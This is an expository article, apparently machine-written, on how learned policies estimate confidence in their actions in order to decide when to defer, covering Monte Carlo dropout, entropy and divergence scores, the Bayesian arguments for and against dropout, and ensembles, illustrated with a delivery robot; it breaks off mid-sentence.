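# Estimating a learned policy's confidence in its own decisions: dropout sampling, divergence measures and success-rate averages

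## What it means for a policy to be certain of its action

In machine learning, a policy is a function, usually a neural network, that takes in what an agent observes and returns a probability for each available action. The agent may be a robot, a game character or a piece of software. The network returns probabilities for any input of the right size, even one unlike anything in its training, so the agent always has an action to take, whether or not it has learned what to do. A confidence score estimates how certain the policy is of that action. When the score is low, the agent can defer by handing the decision, or temporary control, to an expert, which may be a person, a program or a stronger model.

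### A robot at a junction

A delivery robot carrying a parcel along the pavement reaches a junction, where its possible actions are to go left, go right or call its operator. The information it has at that moment (the camera image, its position on the map and the address on the parcel) is its state, or strictly its observation, because a robot rarely senses all of its surroundings. Santana (2025) points out in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that the same algorithms run on either states or observations, with some loss of performance where information is missing.

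The policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of action a in state s. The probabilities of all the actions sum to one and form the action distribution. The last layer of the network computes one score per action, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Scores of 3, 0.5 and −0.5 for going left, going right and calling the operator become probabilities of about 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The robot then either draws an action at random according to these probabilities or takes the most likely one. The policy may choose to call the operator itself. Confidence scores are for a separate rule, which may override the policy and call the operator when the score is poor.

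There are two main ways to train a policy. In reinforcement learning, a designer attaches rewards to outcomes, say 10 points for a delivery. The return from step t onwards is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the only reward arrives three steps from now, the return is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Training puts the robot through many trips and adjusts the network so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. Imitation learning needs no reward. An expert steers the robot, a recorder stores each state together with the action the expert chose, and the simplest method, behavioural cloning, fits the network to those pairs much as one would fit an image classifier to labelled pictures.

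A cloned policy's 0.90 probability of going left approximates how often the demonstrator went left in similar states, while in a policy trained by reward the same number is a by-product of the search for higher returns. The number does not estimate the chance that left is the correct choice in either case.

### Four things "is it confident?" can mean

An engineer who asks whether the robot is confident about going left could be asking any of four questions, and the answers can differ at the same junction.

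A policy can be called certain when one action is much more probable than the rest. Of the possible definitions, this one takes the least computation to check. A single pass through the network gives the action probabilities, and certainty can then be measured by the largest probability or by the entropy, which measures in bits how evenly the probability is spread. This definition is still common. *Q($\gamma_H$)* (2026), a paper on reward-trained agents, divides the entropy by its largest possible value and subtracts the result from one to get the agent's confidence. For the distribution 0.90, 0.07, 0.03, the confidence is about 0.65.

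Many networks fit the same training data about equally well. If a policy goes left and nearly all of these other networks would too, the data probably determined the choice, but if their choices vary widely, the policy's choice depends more on chance differences in training. Training dozens of networks takes a lot of compute, so Monte Carlo dropout instead runs one network several times with randomly chosen units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary.

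A choice can also depend on something unknown. If rain has washed the address off the parcel, every network might agree on what to do for each address, but the robot would still not know which way to turn. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, Müller et al., 2017) describes this problem in self-driving cars, where the camera image at an intersection does not determine whether the driver will turn left or right because it does not show the driver's destination. The paper quotes Pomerleau, the developer of an earlier driving system, who saw his network output two widely different directions at a fork and swing between them. The paper's solution is to give the network the missing information as an extra input, a command such as "turn right at the next intersection". When no one can supply that information, we can still use the same kind of input to measure how much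 the choice depends on it, by feeding the policy each possible address in turn and computing how far its action distribution changes. One suitable measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when all the distributions are identical.

The operator may only want to know whether the parcel will arrive. A moving average of the robot's recent successes can estimate this without access to the network. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) separates the prospect of success from other grounds for confidence, using the example of a doughnut truck that must reach its customer while avoiding a motorcycle gang. The paper's framework has five indicators: how favourable the possible outcomes are, the truck's record on similar trips, whether it has understood its user, whether its model of the world is accurate, and whether its planning method is good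 enough. A truck with a perfect model and a perfect plan can still face poor odds, for example when the supervisor adds a detour and tightens the deadline. Likewise, the delivery robot may be right to go left and still fail because the only road is covered in ice.

### Why action probability misleads

People often use the probability of the chosen action in place of all four answers. Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022), in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, explain why this fails for policies trained by reward. In image classification only one label is correct, so a low top probability suggests doubt, but a robot often has several good actions. If both roads at the junction lead round a park to the same door, a sensible policy might give left and right 0.48 each and calling 0.04. The entropy formula then gives a confidence of only 0.24, although the robot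 is very likely to choose a good action.

Many training methods also flatten the probabilities on purpose by adding an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the distribution spread out, so that the agent keeps trying different actions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the aim of one such method, soft actor-critic, as a high return combined with as much randomness as possible among similarly good actions. Suppose the robot expects returns of 10 for left, 9 for right and 5 for calling, and turns these into probabilities by dividing each by a "temperature" and applying softmax. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005, and the entropy formula gives a confidence of 0.44. At a temperature of 5, they are 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17, and confidence drops to 0.07. The robot's estimates of the three actions are the same in both cases, and only the temperature,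 which the designer picked, has changed. In soft actor-critic, the weight on the entropy bonus acts as this temperature.

The opposite failure, in which a network is confident but wrong in a new state, is more dangerous. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that this follows from the form of a very common type of classifier. A policy that chooses among a fixed set of actions acts as a classifier. A ReLU network, whose units pass positive inputs through and output zero for negative ones, computes a function made of linear pieces. Far enough out in a given direction, the function stays on a single piece, so each action's score rises or falls at a constant rate. The gaps between the scores therefore usually keep widening, and softmax turns a wide gap into a probability close to one. Multiplying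 the three junction scores by four raises the probability of left from 0.90 to above 0.9999, with no new evidence in favour of left.

Bykovets and colleagues scored their agents by the disagreement between several versions of the policy. In their tests, top probability and entropy detected unfamiliar states about as well as chance. Still, the entropy of a single network can sometimes rise in unfamiliar states. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), on robot policies that take camera images and written instructions, acknowledges this but treats the link between entropy and unfamiliarity as indirect. That seems right, because many other things also change the entropy.

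### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty by its cause. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which for a policy mostly means a lack of training experience, so more data would reduce it. A robot that learned on crossroads has this kind of uncertainty when it meets its first roundabout. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or real ambiguity in the situation, and it remains however much data the policy gets. If a caretaker locks the gate on the right-hand road on random mornings, more deliveries will teach the robot how often the gate is locked, but not whether it is locked today. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes these as the reducible and irreducible parts of the total uncertainty.

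The parcel with no address fits neither description well. The address is not random, and further training will not recover it, but one call to the operator would supply it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty that is not aleatoric remains however much of the usual data is collected, but disappears after a single observation from a different source. Asking for the address is also a smaller step than deferral. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "clarification" for cases where the agent keeps control and only seeks information.

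The term "epistemic uncertainty" has more than one meaning. Suppose the training data have ruled out every candidate policy except two, one that always goes left at a junction and one that always goes right. Epistemic uncertainty is then as high as it can be if it is defined as disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it is defined to shrink as the number of plausible models shrinks. *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty measures for language-model agents, uses a case of this kind to argue that the concept has no agreed meaning. Dropout sampling fits the disagreement definition, which is more useful for a robot that has to pick a road, since knowing that only two candidates remain does not help it choose between them.

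### Confidence-Based Autonomy

In Clouse's 1996 "Ask For Help" framework, an agent counted as unsure and sought advice when its quality estimates for all actions were roughly equal. Several robotics groups later used hand-set confidence thresholds to decide when a learner should ask. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009) built a complete training procedure around asking when unsure, extending work that Chernova and Veloso began publishing in 2007.

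The learner starts with no demonstrations. At each decision, a classifier returns an action and a confidence in that action, and the program measures the distance from the current state to the nearest state the teacher has demonstrated. The learner acts alone only if the confidence is above one threshold and the distance is below another. Otherwise it pauses and asks the teacher. The program then adds the teacher's answer to the training data and updates the classifier and both thresholds.

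The distance test is meant to detect unfamiliar states. Chernova and Veloso saw that the classifier's confidence could not do this, because if the demonstrations form a ring, many classifiers are most confident in the empty middle. They set the distance limit at three times the average distance between neighbouring demonstrations. The confidence test is meant to detect ambiguous states, where the teacher chose different actions in situations that look alike to the learner. A single confidence threshold worked badly, producing too many requests in situations the learner already handled well and too few in those it did not. They therefore gave each boundary between actions its own threshold, equal to the classifier's average confidence on the test examples it got wrong there.

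They tested the procedure on a simulated motorway, where a car at a fixed 60 mph had to weave through slower traffic. With the best single threshold they could find by hand, the learner needed 1,008 demonstrations, and its finished policy spent 3.8% of the time in contact with another car. Separate thresholds reduced these figures to 504 and 1.9%. Contact fell to zero only when the teacher could also step in after a mistake and show what the car should have done, which took 703 demonstrations. One of the two authors was the only teacher, so the exact counts may not hold for other teachers.

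### Needless requests and missed requests

A deferring agent can err by asking when it doesn't need to or by not asking when it should. Chernova and Veloso's experiment shows both errors. A version of their learner that never asked and relied only on the teacher's corrections needed 547 demonstrations, about 150 fewer than the full method. They attribute the difference to requests in states where the learner would have acted correctly anyway. But the version that never asked had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 for the full method. They also describe another cause of needless requests, which applies directly to the robot beside the park. When two actions are equally good, teachers choose between them arbitrarily, so the demonstrations conflict and the learner's confidence stays low in those states however often it asks.

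Missed requests for help are harder to notice, since nothing happens at the moment of the error. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the far right. They then moved the coin to random places and let the agent ask for help when its action distribution looked uncertain. The agent rarely asked when it reached the coin, even though the coin's position was the only thing that had changed. It made most of its requests at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin.

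The consequences of each error depend on the setting. For robots working under a human supervisor, *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) lists extra workload and a less efficient team when the robot asks needlessly, and long stoppages or failures beyond recovery when it fails to ask. A request is needless if the expert would do no better, however unsure the agent is. A robot at an unlit junction, for example, gains little by calling an operator who sees only the same dark camera image. For this reason, the best rule in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* does not simply defer wherever uncertainty is highest.

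## Sampling a policy with dropout

Dropout, which randomly switches off units in a network, was introduced to reduce overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Most programs turn dropout off once training ends, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on while the policy acts. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave the method a theory that later authors have disputed.

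### The procedure

A dropout layer sits between two layers of the network and sets each output of the first layer to zero with probability p, the dropout rate. The pattern of dropped units (zeros) and kept units (ones) is called a mask. Most software also multiplies the kept outputs by 1/(1 − p), so that the next layer receives the same total on average as it would without dropout. Here p is always the probability of dropping a unit, although some papers use it for the probability of keeping one.

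1. Train the policy with its dropout layers active, drawing new masks throughout.
2. When the agent has to act, keep the dropout layers on and leave the rest of the network in its normal running mode.
3. Run the network N times on the same observation, with a fresh random mask each time.
4. Store all N action distributions, since the top action alone hides how close the others came.

In many software libraries, the switch that turns on dropout in step 2 also turns on training mode for batch normalisation, which rescales units using statistics of the data. The programmer has to switch on the dropout layers alone, or the outputs will change for a reason other than dropout.

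Suppose the delivery robot's last hidden layer has three active units. At the junction, unit A adds 2 to the score for left. Unit B adds 1 to left and subtracts 0.5 from each of the scores for right and calling. Unit C adds 1 to right. The totals are 3 for left, 0.5 for right and −0.5 for calling, as in the earlier example. Four passes at a dropout rate of 0.2 might go as follows.

| Units off | Left | Right | Call |
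|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| A | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A and B | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.18 |

Unit A contributes most of the score for left, so the output changes a lot when A is dropped. If dozens of units each added a little to left, the four rows would look alike even with a fifth of those units dropped.

In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) used the procedure on agents crossing a simulated frozen lake, a grid with holes in the ice. They passed each observation through the network 100 times with a dropout rate of 0.2 and used the resulting distributions to decide whether the agent consulted a language model.

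### Layers, rate and number of passes

Gal and Ghahramani's theory requires dropout before every layer of weights. They applied it this way in their reinforcement learning agent, but their image classifier had dropout only before its last layer, as was usual at the time. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) applied dropout only to hidden layers because their network had very few inputs, and dropping one could badly damage the information reaching the later layers. They also note that dropout on the output adds noise directly to the prediction.

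Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, found that dropout in the layer just before the output makes the spread grow with the size of the output, so a network looks less certain simply because it is predicting a larger number. They suggest keeping dropout to the inner layers when outputs vary widely. They also found that the spread can vanish, because the last layer often adds a constant, called a bias, which dropout does not affect. When they trained a network on noisy data with a constant average, its weights all went to zero and the bias held the answer, so every pass gave the same output. A policy trained on demonstrations that nearly all go left might likewise store that preference in its biases, and would then look certain about going left in any situation.

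The dropout rate strongly affects how much a policy's outputs vary between runs. In *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Hausknecht and Wagener (2022) ran a small untrained policy with four actions twice on the same state and compared the most likely action from each run. The two actions differed 18% of the time at a rate of 0.1 and 51% at 0.25. At 0.9 they differed 75% of the time, as often as two random picks from four actions would. Larger architectures can be more sensitive. On a task with continuous actions, a transformer's outputs changed about as much at a rate of 0.1 as the simpler network's did at 0.75.

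Engineers usually try several dropout rates and keep the one that scores best on some measure. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) used accuracy, which peaked at rates between 8% and 18%, and settled on 12.5%. The log-likelihood of held-out data is a better measure than accuracy, because a network can choose the right answer while its spread is far too wide or too narrow. For a cloned policy, this is the logarithm of the probability that the averaged distribution gave to the expert's actual choice, so it also penalises unjustified confidence. A rate that suits one task may fail on another. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) reports that 10% worked best for every network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, but did badly on the much larger ImageNet, where the experiments used 5%.

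The number of passes matters in a different way. Pim and Pryer (2026), in *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*, show that the usual estimates of the mean and variance are correct on average for any N from 2 upwards. Extra passes reduce the noise in the estimate but cannot correct for a badly chosen rate. The noise in the estimated variance V is

Var[V] = (1/N) · (μ₄ − μ₂² · (N − 3)/(N − 1))

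where μ₂ is the true variance across all masks and μ₄ is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, which is large when a few masks produce extreme outputs. If the outputs follow a normal curve, the typical error in V, as a fraction of the true variance, works out at √(2/(N − 1)). That is about 82% for 4 passes, 47% for 10 and 14% for 100. With few passes, a robot that calls its operator above a fixed threshold might call on one visit to a junction and not on the next, although nothing has changed. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots, but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate.

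N passes take N times the computation, but not necessarily N times as long. The program can copy the observation N times and process the copies in parallel, each with its own mask. Gal and Ghahramani note that this takes the same time as one pass if the hardware has room for it. Layers before the first dropout layer give the same result every time, so they need to run only once. This helps a robot whose large camera network feeds a small decision network. *Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation* (2020) avoids sampling by calculating how dropout changes the mean and variance of each unit and carrying both through the network in one pass. For example, if a unit has a fixed output E, its output after dropout has mean E(1 − p) and variance E²p(1 − p), before any rescaling.

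### Choosing an action from the samples

The robot must still choose one action. It can run the network once more without dropout and use the samples only to judge confidence, as Monteiro and colleagues' agents do when proposing an action. It can also average the N distributions, which for the four passes above gives 0.67 for left, 0.25 for right and 0.07 for calling. Or it can take a vote by counting the top action of each pass, in which case left wins by three to one. The mean and the vote can favour different actions. If two passes each give left 0.55 and right 0.45, and a third gives right 0.95, left wins the vote but the mean for right is 0.62. The mean is the better default because it takes account of how strongly each pass favours its action.

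Acting on a single random pass is instead a way to explore. The agent tries actions that some version of the network rates highest, a method called Thompson sampling. Gal and Ghahramani tested it on a simulated agent that earned reward for reaching red circles and lost it for touching green ones. The agent reached an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training, while one that explored by occasionally acting at random took 175. However, the dropout agent seemed to stop improving after about 1,000 batches because the random masks kept producing random moves. Those moves only add mistakes when a trained robot just needs to know when to ask for help.

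### Training with dropout, or adding it later

A cloned policy can use dropout as any image classifier does, but dropout is harder to use in reinforcement learning. In policy-gradient methods, the agent acts first, and training adjusts the probabilities of the recorded actions later. Hausknecht and Wagener traced the difficulty to the dropout masks. If the agent acts under one mask and the update draws another, the update adjusts a different policy from the one that acted. An action with probability 0.9 under the first mask may have a probability near zero under the second. The training formula uses the logarithm of that probability, which approaches minus infinity and causes enormous updates. In their tests on simulated walking robots, the common method A2C collapsed. PPO, another common method, did not collapse because it limits the size of each update, but it earned lower reward. Their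 remedy, consistent dropout, stores each mask with its action and uses it again in the update.

None of the six reinforcement learning libraries that Hausknecht and Wagener surveyed supported dropout, so researchers may train a policy normally and add dropout afterwards. Monteiro and colleagues used one of those libraries and describe their method as needing no retraining or change to the network, so they probably trained their policies without dropout.

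Suppose two units, each with an output of 1, feed a single output that should equal 1. Without dropout, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 fit perfectly, as do weights of 3 and −2. If we switch on dropout at a rate of 0.2, without rescaling, the standard deviation of the output is 0.28 for the first pair and 1.44 for the second, although the two networks make identical predictions without dropout. Training with dropout would have ruled out 3 and −2, because dropping either unit causes a large error, and would have moved both weights towards 0.56.

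*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) describes a network trained with dropout as a collection in which any subset of the parameters approximates the data. If a policy was trained without dropout, dropping units may just damage it, and the spread of the sampled outputs partly reflects how training distributed the computation across units. The spread might still be larger in unfamiliar states, but this has to be tested because the theory behind the method does not apply.

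### The Bayesian argument

Bayesian statistics treats the weights of a network as unknown. A prior distribution gives a probability to each possible set of weights ω before any data arrive, and the posterior distribution updates these probabilities in the light of the data D. The ideal policy averages the answers of all possible networks, weighted by the posterior:

p(a | s, D) = ∫ π(a | s, ω) p(ω | D) dω

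Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. Variational inference replaces the posterior with q(ω), the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. It measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

Gal and Ghahramani chose as their family the random weights that dropout produces. In layer i the weight matrix is

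W_i = M_i · diag(z_i)

where M_i is an ordinary trained matrix and each entry of z_i is 0 with probability p_i and 1 otherwise. A zero removes one column of the matrix, which holds all the weights leaving one unit. With the rates fixed in advance, fitting q means finding the matrices M_i that minimise

−∫ q(ω) log p(D | ω) dω + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω))

The first term is small when the sampled networks fit the data well, and the second is small when q stays near the prior. Estimating the first term with one random mask per training example gives the usual dropout training loss. The second term is approximately a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay. People who trained networks with dropout and weight decay were therefore already fitting q. Each pass with a new mask draws one network from q, and the average of N passes estimates the integral.

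The derivation depends on several assumptions. The prior has to be a deep Gaussian process, a particular distribution over functions, and the weight decay has to match it. For n training examples, the correct amount is

λ = (1 − p) l² / (2nτ)

where l describes how smooth the prior expects the function to be and τ is the inverse of the noise variance. Weight decay should therefore shrink as the dataset grows, whereas engineers often leave it fixed. The training loss also has to be a log-likelihood. This holds for a cloned policy, whose loss is minus the log-probability of the expert's action. A policy-gradient loss multiplies each log-probability by a measure of how well the action turned out, which can be negative, so the argument does not carry over directly to policies trained by reward.

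Gal and Ghahramani illustrated the result by rotating an image of a "1" step by step and running it through a classifier of handwritten digits. At some angles the network classified the image as a 5. Over 100 passes, the scores for the competing digits spread so widely that they overlapped, even where a single pass could give a 5 a high probability. They suggest that one would expect the model to refer such an image to a person for labeling.

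### What the samples represent

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that the approximation q is "essentially non-Bayesian". Dropout can produce only the trained weights and copies of them with some entries set to zero. In a test model with ten weights, this allowed 1,024 possible functions, none of which was the true function, so the true function had a probability of zero. The data determine the trained weights, but the probability of each copy depends only on the dropout rate, which a person chose. A Bayesian method would also adjust these probabilities to fit the data.

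*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) makes the related criticism that common variational methods explore the neighbourhood of one solution and so underestimate epistemic uncertainty. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) lists the same weakness for dropout in particular. Large networks can fit the same data in qualitatively different ways, and a path from one solution to another usually passes through networks that fit badly. As Gal and Ghahramani said, q has many peaks, but they are all thinned versions of a single trained network. Dropout cannot sample the networks that other training runs might have produced, such as one that turns right at the junction.

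*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) is more favourable. It interprets dropout as an implicit bootstrap, a method that refits a model to many resamples of its data. Each dropout mask then represents a different view of the training examples. On this account, unfamiliar inputs rely on a broader set of weights than familiar ones, so dropping some weights should change their outputs more. The paper acknowledges that dropping units after training does not fully reproduce the effect of training on different data.

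For a robot deciding when to ask, an exact posterior matters less than a spread that is larger where data are missing. Djupskås and colleagues tested whether dropout provides this by fitting small networks to a wavy curve with a gap in the middle of the training data. They compared dropout with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian network whose weights they sampled by a slower, more exact method. Both alternatives became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the dropout spread stayed about the same everywhere, which contradicts the bootstrap account. When they combined dropout networks trained from different random starting weights, uncertainty rose in the gap because the networks gave different predictions there. Masking within a single training run had not revealed this uncertainty. They call for more experiments before anyone rejects dropout outright.

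Dropout may understate a network's uncertainty in gaps between training data, and there is a mathematical reason for this. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and dropout on its hidden units, *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) shows that the variance of the output is a convex function of the input. On a straight line between two points, a convex function never rises above the higher of its two end values. If a robot trained at noon and at midnight, and dusk lies on a straight line between them in the network's input, the variance of its scores at dusk cannot exceed the larger of the noon and midnight values. Convexity allows the variance to grow outside the data, and Gal and Ghahramani saw this when they extended a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide with a ReLU network. With tanh units, whose output levels off, the spread stayed bounded.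 The theorem does not cover deeper networks, but Djupskås and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers and the spread still did not rise in the gap.

### The spread need not shrink as data grow

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) raise a more basic objection in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as data accumulate, but the spread of the dropout samples need not fall if the dropout rate is fixed.

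The simplest case has a single weight w, which dropout switches off with probability 0.2. The output is therefore w or 0, and the training data have a mean of 1. The expected squared distance between the output and that mean is

0.8(w − 1)² + 0.2

The final 0.2 comes from the runs in which dropout switches the weight off, and no choice of w can reduce it. The best weight is 1, so the output is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. This calculation does not depend on the number of observations, so the standard deviation is 0.4 after ten observations or ten million. If each observation has noise with standard deviation 1 and the prior is very broad, the correct Bayesian uncertainty about the mean is 0.32 after ten observations and 0.0003 after ten million.

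Verdoja and Kyrki worked out the case of K equal weights. For data with mean ȳ, the standard deviation of the output is

ȳ · √(K p(1 − p)) / (K(1 − p) + p)

With 500 weights instead of one, the 0.4 falls to 0.022, although the data are the same. The researchers checked the formula by training 500-weight networks on two datasets with a mean of 10, one far noisier than the other. The formula predicts a variance of 0.050 for both. They measured 0.058 and 0.076, a difference they attributed to sampling noise. In this model, the spread depends on the dropout rate, the width of the network and the size of the answer, not on the amount or noisiness of the data.

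Osband and colleagues prove a version of this result for any network. If every example in the dataset appears twice, the average loss is unchanged, so training has the same best solution and dropout produces the same distribution of outputs. They call the result somewhat contrived, but the behavior it describes can lead to bad decisions. Suppose an agent chooses between two slot machines, one of which pays slightly more often. It stores its estimate for each machine in one weight, drops each weight with probability 0.2, and plays the machine with the higher estimate on a single pass. Even after the agent has learned both payout rates exactly, dropout zeroes the better machine's weight in a fifth of the passes, and the agent chooses the worse machine about 18% of the time, however much more data it collects. An agent sampling from a proper posterior would make that mistake less often as its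 data grew.

The objection is serious for deferral, but it does not rule out using the spread. An agent that compares the spread with a threshold needs it to differ between familiar and unfamiliar states, which it can do without ever reaching zero. However, the size of the spread has no fixed meaning. A spread of 0.4 could come from ten deliveries or ten million, so a threshold chosen for one network, dropout rate and task may not suit another.

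### Fitting the rate to the data

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, agree that the dropout rate should fall towards zero as data accumulate rather than stay fixed. Tuning rates by hand becomes impractical with many layers, and in reinforcement learning the right rate changes as the agent gathers experience. Their method learns the rate along with the weights during training.

Learning the rate requires an objective that says which rate is best. The KL term in the Bayesian derivation provides one. For a layer with K units it is proportional to

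l²(1 − p)‖M‖²/2 − K · H(p)

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of one on-or-off draw. With a fixed rate, H(p) is a constant, so ordinary dropout training can ignore it. When the rate can change, this part of the objective pulls it towards 0.5, where H(p) is largest. The average loss on the data pulls it towards zero, because missing units cause errors. The training program divides the KL term by the number of examples n, so the pull towards 0.5 weakens as the dataset grows, while a wider network strengthens it.

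Gradient-based training cannot adjust the rate through a mask of exact zeros and ones, since a tiny change in the rate usually leaves the mask unchanged. Concrete Dropout replaces each draw with a smooth approximation:

z = sigmoid( (1/t) · [log p − log(1 − p) + log u − log(1 − u)] )

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, t is a small constant such as 0.1, and z is the fraction of the unit's output to remove. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With a dropout rate of p = 0.2, drawing u = 0.9 gives z ≈ 0.9997, which turns the unit almost entirely off, while u = 0.5 gives z ≈ 0.000001, which leaves it almost unchanged. A small change in p now changes z slightly, so gradient descent can adjust p during training.

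For the single weight, this objective gives a best dropout rate of 1/(1 + e^(n/2)) after n observations, assuming noise of standard deviation 1 and a negligible penalty on the weight's size. After ten observations the rate is 0.0067 and the spread is 0.08, a quarter of the correct 0.32. After a hundred the spread is practically zero, when it should be 0.1. Fitting the rate makes the spread shrink as observations accumulate, but in this case it shrinks too fast and the network becomes overconfident.

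The learned dropout rates fell much more slowly in larger networks. Gal and colleagues fitted a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units to points scattered around a straight line. The rates started near 0.5 with ten points and were still between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, though the measured epistemic uncertainty fell throughout. They also tested learned rates on an agent learning to balance a pendulum on a cart. The agent matched the reward that earlier work had achieved with a fixed rate of 0.1, and both the rates and the uncertainty fell over successive episodes. But they applied dropout to a network that predicted the cart's movement, not to a policy, so the experiment does not show that the method works for action distributions.

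Osband and colleagues acknowledge that Concrete Dropout improves the approximation as data grow, but point out that it doesn't guarantee how fast this happens or how close the result comes to exact Bayesian inference. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that the method learns one rate per layer and still works by masking units, which is a more important limit for deferral. The same rate applies to a crossroads the robot has passed a thousand times and to its first roundabout. A lower rate reduces the spread in both places, and any difference between them still has to come from the weights.

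### Ensembles, DropConnect and Masksembles

An ensemble is a set of complete networks trained from different random starting weights, sometimes on different samples of the data, and all of them are run on each observation. The networks can learn different solutions, which copies of one network thinned by dropout cannot do, but each needs its own training run and memory.

An ensemble needs less computation if its members share layers. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband et al., 2016) describes one shared network with ten separate output sections, or heads. In the basic design, each head learns from its own random selection of the data, which the paper compares to dropout with a mask that stays fixed for each data point. The implementation ran about 20% slower than a single network, though sharing layers makes the heads more alike. On Atari games, the method worked equally well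 when every head learned from all the data and the heads differed only because of their random starting weights and separate training targets.

Ensemble members may still agree by accident where they have no data. If an agent has never received a reward, for instance, every member may learn to predict zero everywhere. Osband and colleagues (2018) add a second network with fixed random weights to each member. Training adjusts the first network so that the sum of the two outputs fits the data. Given enough capacity, the members agree where there are observations, and the fixed networks tend to make their predictions differ elsewhere. Osband and colleagues prove that, for linear models with normally distributed noise, this procedure draws exact samples from the posterior if each member also trains on its own noisy copy of the data.

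DropConnect is closer to dropout, but it removes individual weights instead of whole units. Two layers of 100 units have 10,000 weights between them, so removing one weight has a smaller effect than removing one of the 100 units in a layer. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* presents this as a way to reduce the variance that dropout adds to each sampled function. All the samples still come from one set of trained weights.

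Masksembles, one of the methods that Bykovets and colleagues tested on PPO agents, replaces dropout's random masks with a small fixed set. The designer generates perhaps four masks before training and uses them both in training and when the agent acts, so each mask defines one member of a small ensemble. The designer also controls how much the masks overlap, from identical masks, which would give four copies of one network, to masks with no units in common, which would give four separate, smaller networks. Four passes cover every member, and repeating them on the same observation gives exactly the same spread.

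## Turning sampled action distributions into one score

An agent that compares its confidence with a threshold needs one number, but N passes through a network with dropout give N action distributions. Some scores measure how spread out each distribution is, some measure how much the distributions differ from one another, and some combine the two.

Let p_i(a) be the probability that pass i gives to action a, and let p̄(a) be the average of those probabilities over all N passes. The entropy of a distribution p is

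H(p) = −Σ_a p(a) log p(a)

Logarithms to base 2 give an answer in bits. Many papers use natural logarithms, which give nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

### Five summaries

The delivery robot's four passes at the junction gave left probabilities of 0.95, 0.59, 0.98 and 0.18. The last pass preferred right. Five common summaries of those passes are:

| Score | Formula | Value at the junction |
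|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average | H(p̄) | 1.16 bits |
| Average entropy | (1/N) Σ_i H(p_i) | 0.77 bits |
| Variation ratio | share of passes whose top action differs from the commonest one | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation | spread of p_i(a) across passes, averaged over actions | 0.22 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | H(p̄) − (1/N) Σ_i H(p_i) | 0.39 bits |

The entropy of the average distribution, often called total entropy, is high when every pass spreads its probability over several actions, and also when each pass strongly favors one action but the favored action differs between passes. The average of the passes' individual entropies is high only in the first case. The other three scores measure disagreement between passes.

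The variation ratio is the easiest score to explain to an operator, but it discards most of the information in the sampled distributions. A pass that gives left a probability of 0.51 counts the same as one that gives it 0.99, and with four passes and three actions the ratio can only be 0, 0.25 or 0.5.

Bykovets and colleagues measured disagreement in their reward-trained agents by the standard deviation. Their formula uses the raw scores that go into the softmax, although their appendix describes it in terms of action probabilities. Using the probabilities is safer because the raw scores can change without affecting them. For example, dropping a unit that adds 5 to every action's score changes all the raw scores but leaves the probabilities the same.

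### Splitting total entropy in two

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the gap between the first two scores in the table, so

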